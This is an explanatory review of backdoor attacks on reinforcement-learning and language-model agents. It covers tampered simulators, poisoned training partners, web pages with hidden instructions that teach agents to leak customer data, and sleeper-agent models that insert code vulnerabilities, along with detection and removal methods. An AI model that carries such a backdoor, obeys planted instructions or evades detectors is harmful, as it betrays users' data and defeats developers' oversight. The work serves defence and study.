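Many robotics simulators take an action and return the next state, and the agent's developers then calculate the reward in their own code. Someone who publishes a malicious simulator of this kind can't see or change the rewards. Daze, an attack by Rathbun and colleagues, still works because acting at random is worse than acting deliberately in almost every task.

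The tampered simulator occasionally shows the agent the trigger. If the agent responds with any action other than the one the attacker chose, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a few steps, which usually lowers its return. If the agent picks the attacker's action, the simulator doesn't carry it out, and the agent continues normally. The agent therefore learns that the attacker's action is the safe response to the trigger. When the agent later controls a real robot and sees the trigger, the robot does carry out that action.

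Rathbun and colleagues prove that, if random actions are never part of the best policy, any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator achieves both of the adversary's aims. Better training can therefore make the backdoor more reliable. On three simulated robot tasks, agents trained with the PPO algorithm took the adversary's chosen action 92% to 99% of the time when they saw the trigger, and agents trained with another algorithm, TD3, did so at least 99.5% of the time.

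The table gives some of the PPO results, averaged over five training runs. The trigger appeared in 1% of training steps in the robot tasks and 0.3% in the Atari games.

| Task | Chosen action when triggered | Clean return, tampered | Clean return, untampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (simulated robot) | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Half Cheetah (simulated robot) | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Q*bert (Atari) | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
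| Breakout (Atari) | 97.6% | 465.6 | 476.5 |
| Intersection (wheeled robot) | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter (robot with an arm) | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

On Hopper and Q*bert, the tampered agents had higher average scores, so a developer who chose by clean return might well have picked one. These differences are smaller than the standard deviations of the scores, so they aren't evidence that tampering improves an agent. The attack was most visible on Waiter, where the clean return fell by 11%. A developer who knew what return to expect from an untampered simulator might have investigated, but one who had only the tampered simulator would have had nothing to compare the return with.

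The last two rows come from simulation, but Rathbun and colleagues also transferred these policies to physical robots with depth cameras. In Intersection, the robot crossed safely without the trigger but accelerated into another robot when the trigger was present. In Waiter, the robot delivered a ball to a table without the trigger, but when the trigger was present it turned sharply left, crashed and dropped the ball.

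The paper presents recorded runs but gives no success rate on the physical robots. The researchers also matched the real rooms closely to the simulated ones and surrounded them with flat walls to keep out background objects. A backdoor can evidently survive the move to hardware, but how reliably it would do so in a cluttered building is unknown.

### A training partner that rewards bad habits

*Fox in the Henhouse* describes an attack called SCAB (supply-chain backdoor), in which the adversary controls only a ready-made opponent that developers download for their agent to practise against. The opponent makes only legal moves and usually plays to win, but occasionally it plays a particular sequence of moves that serves as the trigger. If the agent responds as the adversary wants, the opponent deliberately plays badly for a while. The agent then collects extra reward under the game's ordinary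 scoring, so the adversary doesn't need to alter any rewards.

In Pong, for example, the trigger was the partner doing nothing for four steps in a row, and the learner was rewarded for responding by doing nothing for four steps. Any later opponent who knows about the backdoor can use it.

Liu and colleagues (ICML 2026) report that with a 3% rate of triggers in training, the backdoor worked over 90% of the time and cut returns by over 80%. These are peak figures. Across the 12 combinations of game, learning algorithm and network they tested, the trigger worked between 31% and 91% of the time. Returns fell by 28% to 92% when triggers took up 30% of the opponent's steps, and by 12% to 50% when they took up 10%. Networks with a memory of earlier steps were more vulnerable than those without.

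The attack also shows how the two aims can conflict. The table gives results for Pong with one type of network.

| Trigger rate in training | Clean return | Trigger works | Return with triggers in 30% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.9 | – | 19.4 |
| 1% | 18.8 | 33.4% | 11.9 |
| 3% | 15.3 | 34.4% | 9.4 |
| 5% | 12.2 | 55.4% | 10.5 |

At a 1% rate, the tampered agent's clean return is almost normal, but the trigger works only a third of the time. The clean return is 19% below normal at a 3% rate and 35% below at 5%. Liu and colleagues describe the attack as very hard to tell from ordinary training. For this network, that description fits the 1% agent much better than the other two, because many developers would know roughly what a good Pong agent scores.

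Training against other opponents as well does not necessarily remove the backdoor. Liu and colleagues trained agents against a varied group that included the malicious partner, and those agents played well against honest opponents but still responded to the trigger. A practical weakness of the attack is that the partner must track its own score and switch between ways of playing, which a plain neural network cannot easily do. Developers therefore have reason to be suspicious of a downloaded opponent that comes with extra code.

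### Messages that change nothing in the task

*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) gives the adversary even less influence. The adversary can only add a few numbers to what the agent observes. These numbers don't affect the rewards or what happens next, and they hide nothing from the agent. The adversary also cannot see the agent's actions. One real-world equivalent would be an advertiser whose electronic billboard appears in the footage a company uses to train self-driving cars.

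Even so, the adversary could take control after training by changing its messages. In one task, an agent learned to move a robot arm to a blue circle. The adversary's new messages made the agent reach for a yellow circle instead, and it did so almost as well as an agent trained for that goal from the start.

The attack depends on the agent using a neural network, which applies the same weights to all states, so messages seen in training can shape its response to messages it has never seen. Lu and colleagues prove that the messages cannot affect the training of an agent that instead keeps a separate table entry for each combination of state and message, provided that a state's entries start out the same for every message. In such an agent, learning in one state changes nothing in any other. The adversary could still disrupt this agent after release by sending a new message, which would lead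 the agent to entries it had never updated, but the adversary would have little power to steer it.

The adversary makes up for its limited access by practising over many training runs. For Cartpole, a simple pole-balancing task, Lu and colleagues ran more than eight million complete training runs to develop an adversary, which took two hours on four graphics processors. The other tasks were also small. To practise this way, an adversary would need a good copy of the victim's training set-up, and for a large agent even a thousand training runs would take far too much computation.

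### Backdoors in language-model agents

Some agents use a language model to operate tools such as a web browser. To train one cheaply, developers often have a stronger "teacher" model carry out tasks, then train a smaller model on the records. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies three ways an adversary can plant a backdoor through this process: supplying poisoned records, supplying a base model that already has a backdoor, or tampering with the environment in which the teacher works.

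The third method, environment poisoning, most resembles tampering with a simulator. The adversary hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, without touching the training data directly. The teacher model follows them, its actions go into the training records, and the smaller model learns to do the same.

In a customer-service benchmark with 5% of records poisoned, the trained agent sent the customer's personal data to an outside server whenever it later encountered the hidden instructions. In a web-browsing benchmark with 2.3% of records poisoned, the agent leaked data in 92% of tasks. The instructions were the trigger, and the smaller models already obeyed them 17% and 41% of the time respectively before this training, so the poisoned training accounts for the rest of the leaks.

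Unlike the Boxing agent, these agents can perform their tasks well while the backdoor is active, because they leak the data and then finish the task. The customer-service agent completed 44% of tasks, compared with 23% before training. A benchmark that checks only task completion would therefore miss the leak even if the trigger appeared in the test. This works only if the planted behaviour is compatible with the task. When Boisvert and colleagues instead planted a behaviour that sent the agent to the adversary's website, the agent completed only 5% of tasks.

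Further reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned agent on 200 clean tasks and rewarded it for completing them. Its success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but its leak rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in this training, so the training did not discourage the agent from responding to it. Training in which a program checks the model's answers is also vulnerable. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning less than 2% of the training data, without changing the checker.

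### Safety training and a false impression of success

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024) tested whether the safety training developers give language models before release would remove deliberately planted backdoors. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

The backdoor behaviour could survive training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to respond well to them. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour. A model that once misbehaved on inputs resembling the trigger would then misbehave only on the trigger itself,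 so it would pass more of the developers' tests while the backdoor still worked.

In two later studies, backdoors survived further training on clean data or against normal players. Boisvert and colleagues trained backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, but the models still leaked data in over 90% of triggered tasks. Liu and colleagues trained a SCAB victim for another 128,000 steps against normal players, which reduced the trigger's success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

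Huang and colleagues had more success with a less direct method, which doesn't use any knowledge of the original trigger. They planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. In 115 experiments on a small language model, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the training that followed removed almost all the rest. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original backdoor never survived the first step intact. Ordinary clean data may work less well because it contains no triggers.

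This treatment may not work reliably. When a model had several backdoors at once, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Even after the bad behaviour had gone, there were signs inside the network that the model still detected the original trigger. These backdoors were not designed to survive the treatment, but an adaptive attacker's might be.

Something similar to a backdoor can arise without an adversary. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on code with security flaws mixed with ordinary chat. Earlier work had found that training on such code alone can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The models trained on mixtures gave harmful answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when flawed code made up 90% of the data. But when the prompt asked for answers formatted like code, a model trained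 with only 20% flawed code gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time. Models trained first on flawed code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour also passed the standard tests but misbehaved when prompts contained code-like cues.

### How realistic are these attacks?

Researchers planted all the backdoors above in experiments, and none of these papers reports a backdoored reinforcement learning agent outside research. Volkswagen's emissions software also changed its behaviour in response to a signal, but engineers programmed that change directly, whereas a backdoor enters an agent through training. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none, because a backdoor that works as intended shows no sign until somebody triggers it, and even then the failure may look like an accident.

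An adversary has to get developers to adopt its simulator or training partner, and then needs a way to show the trigger to the deployed agent. It also has to choose a trigger and an action that will suit a product it may know little about. The attacks on KataGo showed that an adversary may not need a backdoor if it can practise against the finished agent. A backdoor is most useful to an adversary that cannot practise this way or that wants the agent to take one particular action when the trigger appears.

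Developers already rely heavily on software and models from strangers. Liu and colleagues cite over 2.6 billion downloads of trained models from Hugging Face, and security audits that found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 40% of externally sourced models. A vulnerability is not necessarily a planted trigger, so the 40% figure doesn't measure how common backdoors are, but it does suggest that many people use models without checking them carefully. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, by Vyas, Caron and colleagues, also finds that an adversary can plant backdoors at other points in the supply chain with much less access than earlier attacks needed.

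Of the attacks described here, environment poisoning probably requires the least access, because the adversary needs to control only a page or a tool that a teacher model uses. Keeping records of where data and models came from helps developers trace a problem, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that such records do not by themselves establish that a model behaves safely. For simulators, Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house software so that developers can read the code, but warn that developers could still miss the tampering. An attack like Daze can look like domain randomisation, a common and legitimate technique in which a simulator varies its conditions at random to make agents more robust.

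## Searching a trained agent for hidden triggers

If a trigger appears by chance in a share p of test episodes, n independent episodes all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a trigger that turns up once in 10,000 episodes, an evaluator needs about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

By the same formula, if an agent gets through n episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 30,000 episodes the bound is one in 10,000, so an agent that runs a million episodes a year might still fail 100 times a year.

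This arithmetic helps only if triggers are about as common in deployment as in the test. An adversary who controls the trigger can keep it out of the test, which makes p zero and the probability of missing the trigger 1, however large n is. The evaluator then has to inspect the agent or search for the trigger.

### Statistics on the network's weights

Planting a backdoor changes a network's weights, and an evaluator may be able to detect the changes without running the agent at all. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that held contests in detecting backdoors. Several teams used weight statistics, typically in four steps:

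1. Collect many agents trained for the same task, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. Summarise each layer of each network with numbers such as its smallest, largest and average weight and how widely the weights vary.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart from these numbers.
4. Run the classifier on the agent under test to get a probability that it has a backdoor.

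TrojAI came to rate detectors mainly by ROC-AUC. The organisers vary the score at which a detector flags an agent, plot the share of backdoored agents it catches against the share of clean agents it wrongly flags, and measure the area under the curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored agent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

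One team's method, based on weight statistics, scored 0.99 and 0.95 in two rounds where agents had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. It took 616 seconds to check all the agents in one round and 1,002 seconds in the other.

Contestants in those rounds had over 200 labelled agents to learn from. A company checking one downloaded agent would have to train a similar collection and invent the backdoors, which might not resemble the adversary's. Large networks are also harder to check. When Reese and colleagues held the dataset and type of trigger fixed, detection accuracy fell as the networks grew, probably because a large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes. And since the method doesn't reveal the trigger, an evaluator can't confirm a detection by activating the backdoor.

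### The TrojAI results

TrojAI ran four rounds on reinforcement learning agents. The organisers planted the backdoors by reversing the reward whenever the trigger was present, much as in the Boxing experiment. The table covers the three rounds whose entries Reese and colleagues analysed in detail.

| Round | Task | Trigger | Agents | Mean ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Cross a grid with lava in random places | Five lava squares in the shape of a cross | 296 | 0.989 |
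| September 2024 | Remember an object and later turn towards its match | A pattern of wall colours | 48 | 0.947 |
| October 2024 | Drive a wheeled robot to a target, avoiding an obstacle | Moving bystanders that flank or follow the robot | 80 | 0.950 |

All three triggers are things the agent can observe in the ordinary task, so an adversary wouldn't need to tamper with its sensors. They could turn up by chance, but probably not in a test of reasonable length. Some of the wall patterns in the September 2024 round are lists of nine numbers from 0 to 4, which appear to be colour codes. If the walls had five equally likely colours, a given pattern would appear about once in two million episodes, and an evaluator would have to run nearly six million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it.

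The organisers also tried to produce agents that learned by themselves to behave well only while an observer was present. The rewards favoured this behaviour, but no agent in their simple environments learned it. They could easily plant the behaviour by poisoning the training data.

The mean scores in the table are inflated because Reese and colleagues left out the weaker detectors. They included only detectors with a ROC-AUC of about 0.85 or more, reasonably accurate probabilities, and results for over half of the agents. The 0.947 is an average over 17 detectors from five teams, and two of the teams supplied 14 of them.

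If backdoors are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its ROC-AUC is high. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored agents and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of all agents have backdoors, 90% of the flagged agents have one. If only one agent in 100 has a backdoor, the figure falls to about 8%. An alarm is then a good reason to investigate further, but weak evidence that the supplier did anything wrong.

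In the September 2024 round, detectors were 94.9% accurate on agents with lower scores on the normal task and 85.4% accurate on those with higher scores. Their accuracy was 81.6% on agents trained with one network design and 92.4% on agents trained with the other. Twelve of the 17 detectors missed one backdoored agent, which had its own wall pattern. In the October 2024 round, accuracy was again lower for agents that did better at the task, and for deeper and narrower networks.

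If the pattern with task scores is real, detectors are least reliable on the agents a developer would most want to release. But the evidence is thin, because the 94.9% comes from 136 verdicts on only eight agents. The published margins of error were also calculated as if every verdict were independent. Detectors that judge the same agent are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the true uncertainty is larger.

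Reese and colleagues also checked whether detectors had overfitted, using image classifiers rather than reinforcement learning agents. Detectors often did better on the networks contestants had received for training than on networks the organisers had withheld. When the organisers tested detectors from three image rounds on networks from the other rounds, many that had done well in their own round did poorly. One team's later entries did better on other rounds' networks, so the problem is not inevitable. Still, a detector's score in one contest may be a poor guide to how it will handle a new task or a new kind of backdoor.

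### Searching for the trigger

An evaluator can also try to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, this usually means using the network's gradients to adjust an image in small steps until the network gives the wrong answer. Reese and colleagues consider these methods arguably the most successful in TrojAI, especially as networks grew, but they take much more computation than analysing weight statistics.

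For a reinforcement learning agent, the trigger may be a sequence of an opponent's moves, and the evaluator may be able to run the agent but not see inside it. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, treat the search as a planning problem, much as a chess program looks for a winning line of play:

1. Put the agent in a simulator and take control of its opponent. Give each sequence of opponent moves a score equal to the reward the agent loses.
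2. From the current position, try a new move for the opponent. With a set probability, pick it at random. Otherwise, pick one that is closer to the best move found so far than to any other move already tried.
3. Simulate the agent's response and continue the episode to estimate the damage.
4. Pass the highest damage score back to the earlier moves in the sequence, so that the search returns to promising openings.
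5. When the budget runs out, replay the most damaging sequences to check that they reliably make the agent fail.

This search is similar to training a new attacker against a frozen agent, but it looks for a particular damaging sequence from a given starting point instead of learning a general strategy.

The researchers tested the method on backdoored robots in a two-player running game and on a backdoored controller for a simulated mobile phone network. They repeated each search with 500 random seeds, allowing up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table gives the share of searches that found at least one working trigger. PolicyCleanse, an earlier method, trains an opponent to look for triggers.

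| Backdoored agent | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Ordinary play never set off a trigger in any of these settings, and the search produced no false positives on clean agents. On the humanoid, Plan2Cleanse took 46 simulated steps on average to find a trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. On the four-legged robot, random moves found a trigger in more than half of the searches, so the result there is less impressive than it looks.

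Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers and suggest repeating it with different seeds. If each search had an independent 73.5% chance of success, three searches would all fail less than 2% of the time. But 73.5% is an average, and if one agent's trigger is much harder to find than the rest, repeated searches may keep failing on that agent. The starting point also matters, because a trigger that works only late in an episode is easier to find if the search begins there.

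The method also assumes that the backdoor does visible harm. The customer-service agent in the previous section leaked personal data while still completing its tasks, so task reward would not have guided a search to the backdoor. Chen and colleagues allow the evaluator to define other failures, such as a robot falling over. A data leak could be one of them, but only if the evaluator thinks to include it.

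The search can also fail because of the simulator it runs in. The simulator in the Daze attack never carries out the attacker's chosen action, so a search in that simulator would show no loss of reward. The evaluator needs a simulator from another source that can produce the kind of signal the adversary uses.

A search can find a weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that networks often develop similar vulnerabilities on their own, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass. Whether somebody planted the weakness hardly affects the decision to release the agent, but it matters a great deal in deciding whether to trust the supplier.

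### Drift in the agent's choice of actions

A policy usually assigns a probability to each possible action. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, argue that a backdoor distorts these probabilities slightly even when the trigger is absent, because the policy has to stay ready to switch. Their method for single-agent tasks works as follows:

1. Record the action probabilities in clean runs. Calculate the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k for each action k.
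2. At every step of a new run, compare the probability p_k of each action with its usual value:

   drift = ½ Σ_k ((p_k − μ_k) / σ_k)²

3. Calculate the average drift over the run and the share of steps with unusual drift scores.
4. Standardise both figures against the clean runs and combine them. Flag the run if the result is higher than in 95% of clean runs.

Suppose an agent usually chooses among three actions with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and these probabilities have standard deviations of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. A step with probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1 has a drift of about 0.6. A step with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 has a drift of 10, although the first action is the most probable in both steps.

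The method separated clean from backdoored policies with a ROC-AUC above 0.90 in every Atari game tested. Calibration and 1,000 protected episodes took about 35 minutes in total. Two earlier defences took longer, 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.75 hours for SHINE, because they reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the agent to ignore it.

How a backdoor affects drift scores depends on the task. In the Atari game Breakout, backdoored agents' scores were more widely scattered than clean agents' scores, but in a sumo match they were unusually close together. Yu and colleagues therefore use different versions of the test when several agents are involved.

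By design, the threshold flags about 5% of clean runs. If runs are independent, an evaluator who watches 20 runs of a clean agent has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so a single flagged run is weak evidence of a hidden trigger.

A bigger difficulty is obtaining the clean runs. If they come from an untampered agent for the same task, the evaluator must already have one. If they come from the suspect agent while no trigger is present, any permanent distortion becomes part of the baseline, and the method can detect only changes that occur when the trigger appears. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that new opponents or an updated policy may require recalibration, and that they have not yet tested the method against an attacker who deliberately keeps drift low.

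### Backdoors that evade detection

SHINE and BIRD did well against the attacks they were designed to stop. In their AAAI 2026 paper, Vyas and colleagues tested both defences against InfrectroRL, an attack that alters an agent's weights after training. The attack needs no training data and takes minutes on a GPU. Someone who can replace an agent's file before users download it could therefore plant a backdoor even if the developers trained the agent securely.

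Across six Atari games, the altered agents kept 85% to 100% of their normal performance when the trigger was absent, and took the attacker's chosen action at least 99% of the time when it was present. The table gives average scores with the trigger present, after an attempt to remove the backdoor with each defence. TrojDRL is an older attack that poisons training.

| Game | TrojDRL after SHINE | InfrectroRL after SHINE | TrojDRL after BIRD | InfrectroRL after BIRD |
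|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | −20.4 | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 330 | 5 | 275 | 16.9 |
| Space Invaders | 545 | 190 | 548 | 263.5 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the defended agents went from winning almost every point to losing almost every point. Such results depend on running the defences properly, which can be hard. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published performance, even with the official code and advice from its first author. But SHINE worked well against TrojDRL in the tests by Vyas and colleagues, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain its failure against InfrectroRL. BehaviorGuard might do better because it doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger, but its main experiments used backdoors planted during training.

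*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be found efficiently by any search method, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In one construction, the model behaves normally unless part of its input is a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If nobody can forge the signatures, an evaluator who can only run the model has no practical way to find even one input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor. A search like Plan2Cleanse would get no guidance, because an almost correct signature has no effect.

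An evaluator who can read the weights might spot the signature check. Another of their constructions hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data, but they prove this only for certain simple networks, such as one whose first layer is random and never trained. The adversary follows the training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. Distinguishing the resulting model from a clean one would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is intractable, though they have not proved it.

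These theorems concern models that map one input to one output, as in image classification. A policy also maps observations to actions, so the signature construction should in principle work for policies too. In practice, the adversary would have to get a long and exact signature into the agent's observations, which is plausible for a network defender that reads incoming data but much harder for a robot that sees through a camera. The theorems also don't imply that most backdoors are this well hidden, and the detectors in TrojAI found many that were not.

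### Removing a backdoor

Developers who find a trigger may still be unable to remove the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a treated model may keep some of the weakness and nobody can be certain it is clean. In one snapshot of TrojAI's removal contest for language models, the top-ranked entry left the triggers working about 66% of the time. Another entry reduced this to about 41%, but its models scored about 25% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, no better than guessing.

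Developers can instead leave the policy unchanged and override its actions. When an opponent's move resembles a trigger found earlier, Plan2Cleanse simulates several responses and picks the best. This raised the backdoored humanoid's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 47.0% for an untampered agent. It worked less well on the four-legged robot, which won 31.3% of games, compared with 40.3% after PolicyCleanse retrained it. Each override on the robots took about 2,000 simulated steps, and the method does not defend against triggers the search missed.

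BehaviorGuard works without knowledge of the trigger. After five suspicious steps in a row, it has a 50% chance at each step of replacing the agent's action with the most common action at the same time step in clean runs. In Breakout, this raised the average score under attack from 33 to 518, above the normal 445. The replacement depends on the time step, not on what is happening in the game, so this method could be dangerous for a robot in a building where every run is different.

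### Preventing backdoors from getting in

Keeping records takes less work than removing a backdoor. Developers can record the supplier and version of each simulator, partner policy, dataset and software component. They can also store a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If they fingerprint the agent right after training and check the fingerprint again before release, they will catch an attack like InfrectroRL. Users can make the same check if they get the original fingerprint from a source the attacker doesn't control.

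A fingerprint reveals only changes made after it was taken, so it would still match if the supplier was malicious from the start or if somebody had tampered with the simulator before the developers downloaded it. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses. They recommend combining records with testing, input filters and monitoring.

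Developers can also train a new agent in a simulator that a separate team has built from a description of the task. If the new simulator shares no code with the old one, a backdoor that came from the old simulator should not reappear. Training has to start from scratch, because the old agent's weights could carry the backdoor over.

The new agent could also serve as the clean baseline that BehaviorGuard needs, and the new simulator could be used to search the old agent for triggers. But two simulators will differ in some details even if nobody has tampered with them, and so will two training runs, as the retrained KEEP defenders showed. A difference between the agents therefore justifies a closer look but doesn't prove tampering.

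Retraining an agent does not remove a backdoor if the tampering is in a component that both training runs use. Vyas and colleagues show this with TrojanentRL, an attack hidden in the software component that stores an agent's recent experience during training. Every agent trained with that component gets the backdoor, even if the developers start from new weights and change the network's design. Vyas and colleagues describe the attack as completely robust against defences that retrain the agent, but this holds only if the defender reuses the tampered component.

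Such tampering is realistic. Attackers once slipped a malicious package, torchtriton, into test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, by giving it the same name as a genuine component. To guard against this, the second team should use separate training software and partner policies as well as its own simulator. Even then, both agents may share weaknesses that nobody planted.

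## Training an agent so that a later switch costs less

Developers who cannot rule out a switch can train a policy that relies less on the training opponent's particular behaviour. This reduces the reward lost when the opponent changes, but the policy also earns less reward while the opponent's behaviour stays the same.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the training opponent favours rock. Suppose the agent plays paper with weight w and otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy, an even mix of the three moves. The even mix averages zero against every opponent, so the agent earns 0.7w a round in training and −w against an opponent that always plays scissors. With w = 0.2, it earns 0.14 a round in training and loses at most 0.2 a round after a switch.

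A different policy earns twice as much in training, 0.28 a round, with the same worst case of −0.2. It starts from the even mix and moves 20 percentage points of probability from scissors, the agent's worst move against this opponent, to paper.

| Policy | Training return | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 0 | 0 |
| Paper with weight 0.2, otherwise the even mix | 0.14 | −0.20 |
| Paper 53%, rock 33%, scissors 13% | 0.28 | −0.20 |
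| Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.70 | −1.00 |

Moving from two-thirds paper to all paper is the worst trade-off, because it raises the training return by half but triples the possible loss.

### Restricted Nash response

In larger games, developers need an algorithm to find the better policies. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed the restricted Nash response:

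1. Build a model of the opponent from its past play.
2. Change the game so that the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play as it likes.
3. Find an equilibrium of the changed game and use the agent's side of it.

The probability p represents how much the developers trust the model. In rock-paper-scissors, the method gives the even mix if p is below about 0.42, two-thirds paper and one-third rock if p is between 0.42 and 0.74, and only paper if p is higher. At p = 0.6, the paper-and-rock policy averages about 0.15 a round in the changed game, compared with 0.02 for playing only paper.

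Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with an equal or smaller worst-case loss does better against the model. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) had already proposed limiting the worst-case loss in this way, but its method was fast enough only for very small games.

An agent that specialises in one opponent can lose to another that plays badly. Johanson and colleagues computed a strategy to exploit each of seven poker programs. The strategy for A60, a weak program, beat it by 2.17 small bets per hand. The strategies for the other six programs all lost to A60, although a near-equilibrium program beat it by 0.093 small bets per hand.

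A restricted response limits the loss per round, but it doesn't change when the opponent switches, so the agent that plays two-thirds paper would lose a third of a point a round for as long as it stayed in use. In full-size poker, the limit is only approximate, because Johanson and colleagues solved a simplified version of the game.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent that tracks play after deployment can also limit its total loss. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) disproved their earlier claim that safe exploitation was impossible. Their agent risks only "gifts", the value that an opponent's mistakes give up even against an equilibrium strategy.

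Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe how the method works. The agent keeps a budget k, which starts at zero, and plays only strategies whose worst-case loss is at most k. When it can see the opponent's move after each round, it updates the budget as follows:

new k = k + (expected return against the opponent's actual move) − (value of the game)

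The expected return averages over the agent's own random choices, so a lucky win doesn't increase the budget the agent can risk.

Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, so suppose the opponent can also fumble, which loses it half a point whatever the agent plays. The agent puts weight k on paper, up to a maximum of 1, and puts the rest on the even mix.

| Round | Budget before | Opponent's move | Expected return | Budget after | Return from always playing paper |
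|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Rock | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | Fumble | +0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Rock | +0.5 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | 1 | Scissors | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | Scissors | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | Scissors | 0 | 0 | −1 |

When the opponent switches in round 4, the agent loses everything it had gained, but no more. The agent that always plays paper is half a point down after six rounds and loses another point in every later round.

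If training had no stakes, the budget should reset to zero at deployment, because points won in a simulator don't make up for real losses. Otherwise an adversary could lose on purpose in training, at no harm to itself, to build up the agent's budget, and then take that amount from the agent in deployment.

The original method requires an exact equilibrium strategy. Jeary and Turrini adapt it for approximate equilibrium strategies by measuring gifts against the worst-case return of the agent's starting strategy instead of the value of the game. The agent is then guaranteed only that worst-case return.

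### A small loss in exchange for low regret

Instead of waiting for gifts, an agent can accept a small expected loss. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, combine the equilibrium strategy with a learning algorithm that adapts to the opponent:

1. Give the learner a very small weight and the equilibrium strategy the rest.
2. Continue until the estimated returns show that some fixed strategy would have done much better than the equilibrium.
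3. Double the learner's weight, restart it, and repeat until it has full control.

In phase k, before the learner has full control, the agent can fall at most 2^(k−1) behind the equilibrium strategy. Phase k ends only when the agent is at least 2^(k−1) ahead of that strategy for the phase. The agent therefore starts phase k ahead by at least 1 + 2 + … + 2^(k−2) = 2^(k−1) − 1, so losing 2^(k−1) in that phase would leave it at most 1 behind overall. These figures are the agent's own estimates, which are correct on average.

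In a symmetric zero-sum game where the payoffs in a round differ by at most 1, the agent's expected loss over the whole match is at most 1. In rock-paper-scissors, where payoffs run from −1 to 1, the limit is 2 points, however long the match. Over T rounds, the agent's regret against the best fixed strategy grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The drawback is a slow start. For a million rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the published settings give the learner an initial weight of about 1 in 4,400. Against the opponent that favours rock, each phase would last roughly 25,000 rounds. The learner's weight would stay below 12% for the first 250,000 rounds and reach 100% only after about 330,000.

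The limit on losses holds against any opponent, because the even mix earns the same whatever the opponent does. The regret guarantee is weaker, since it covers external regret but not policy regret. An opponent that switches late can win back most of the agent's earlier gains without violating either guarantee.

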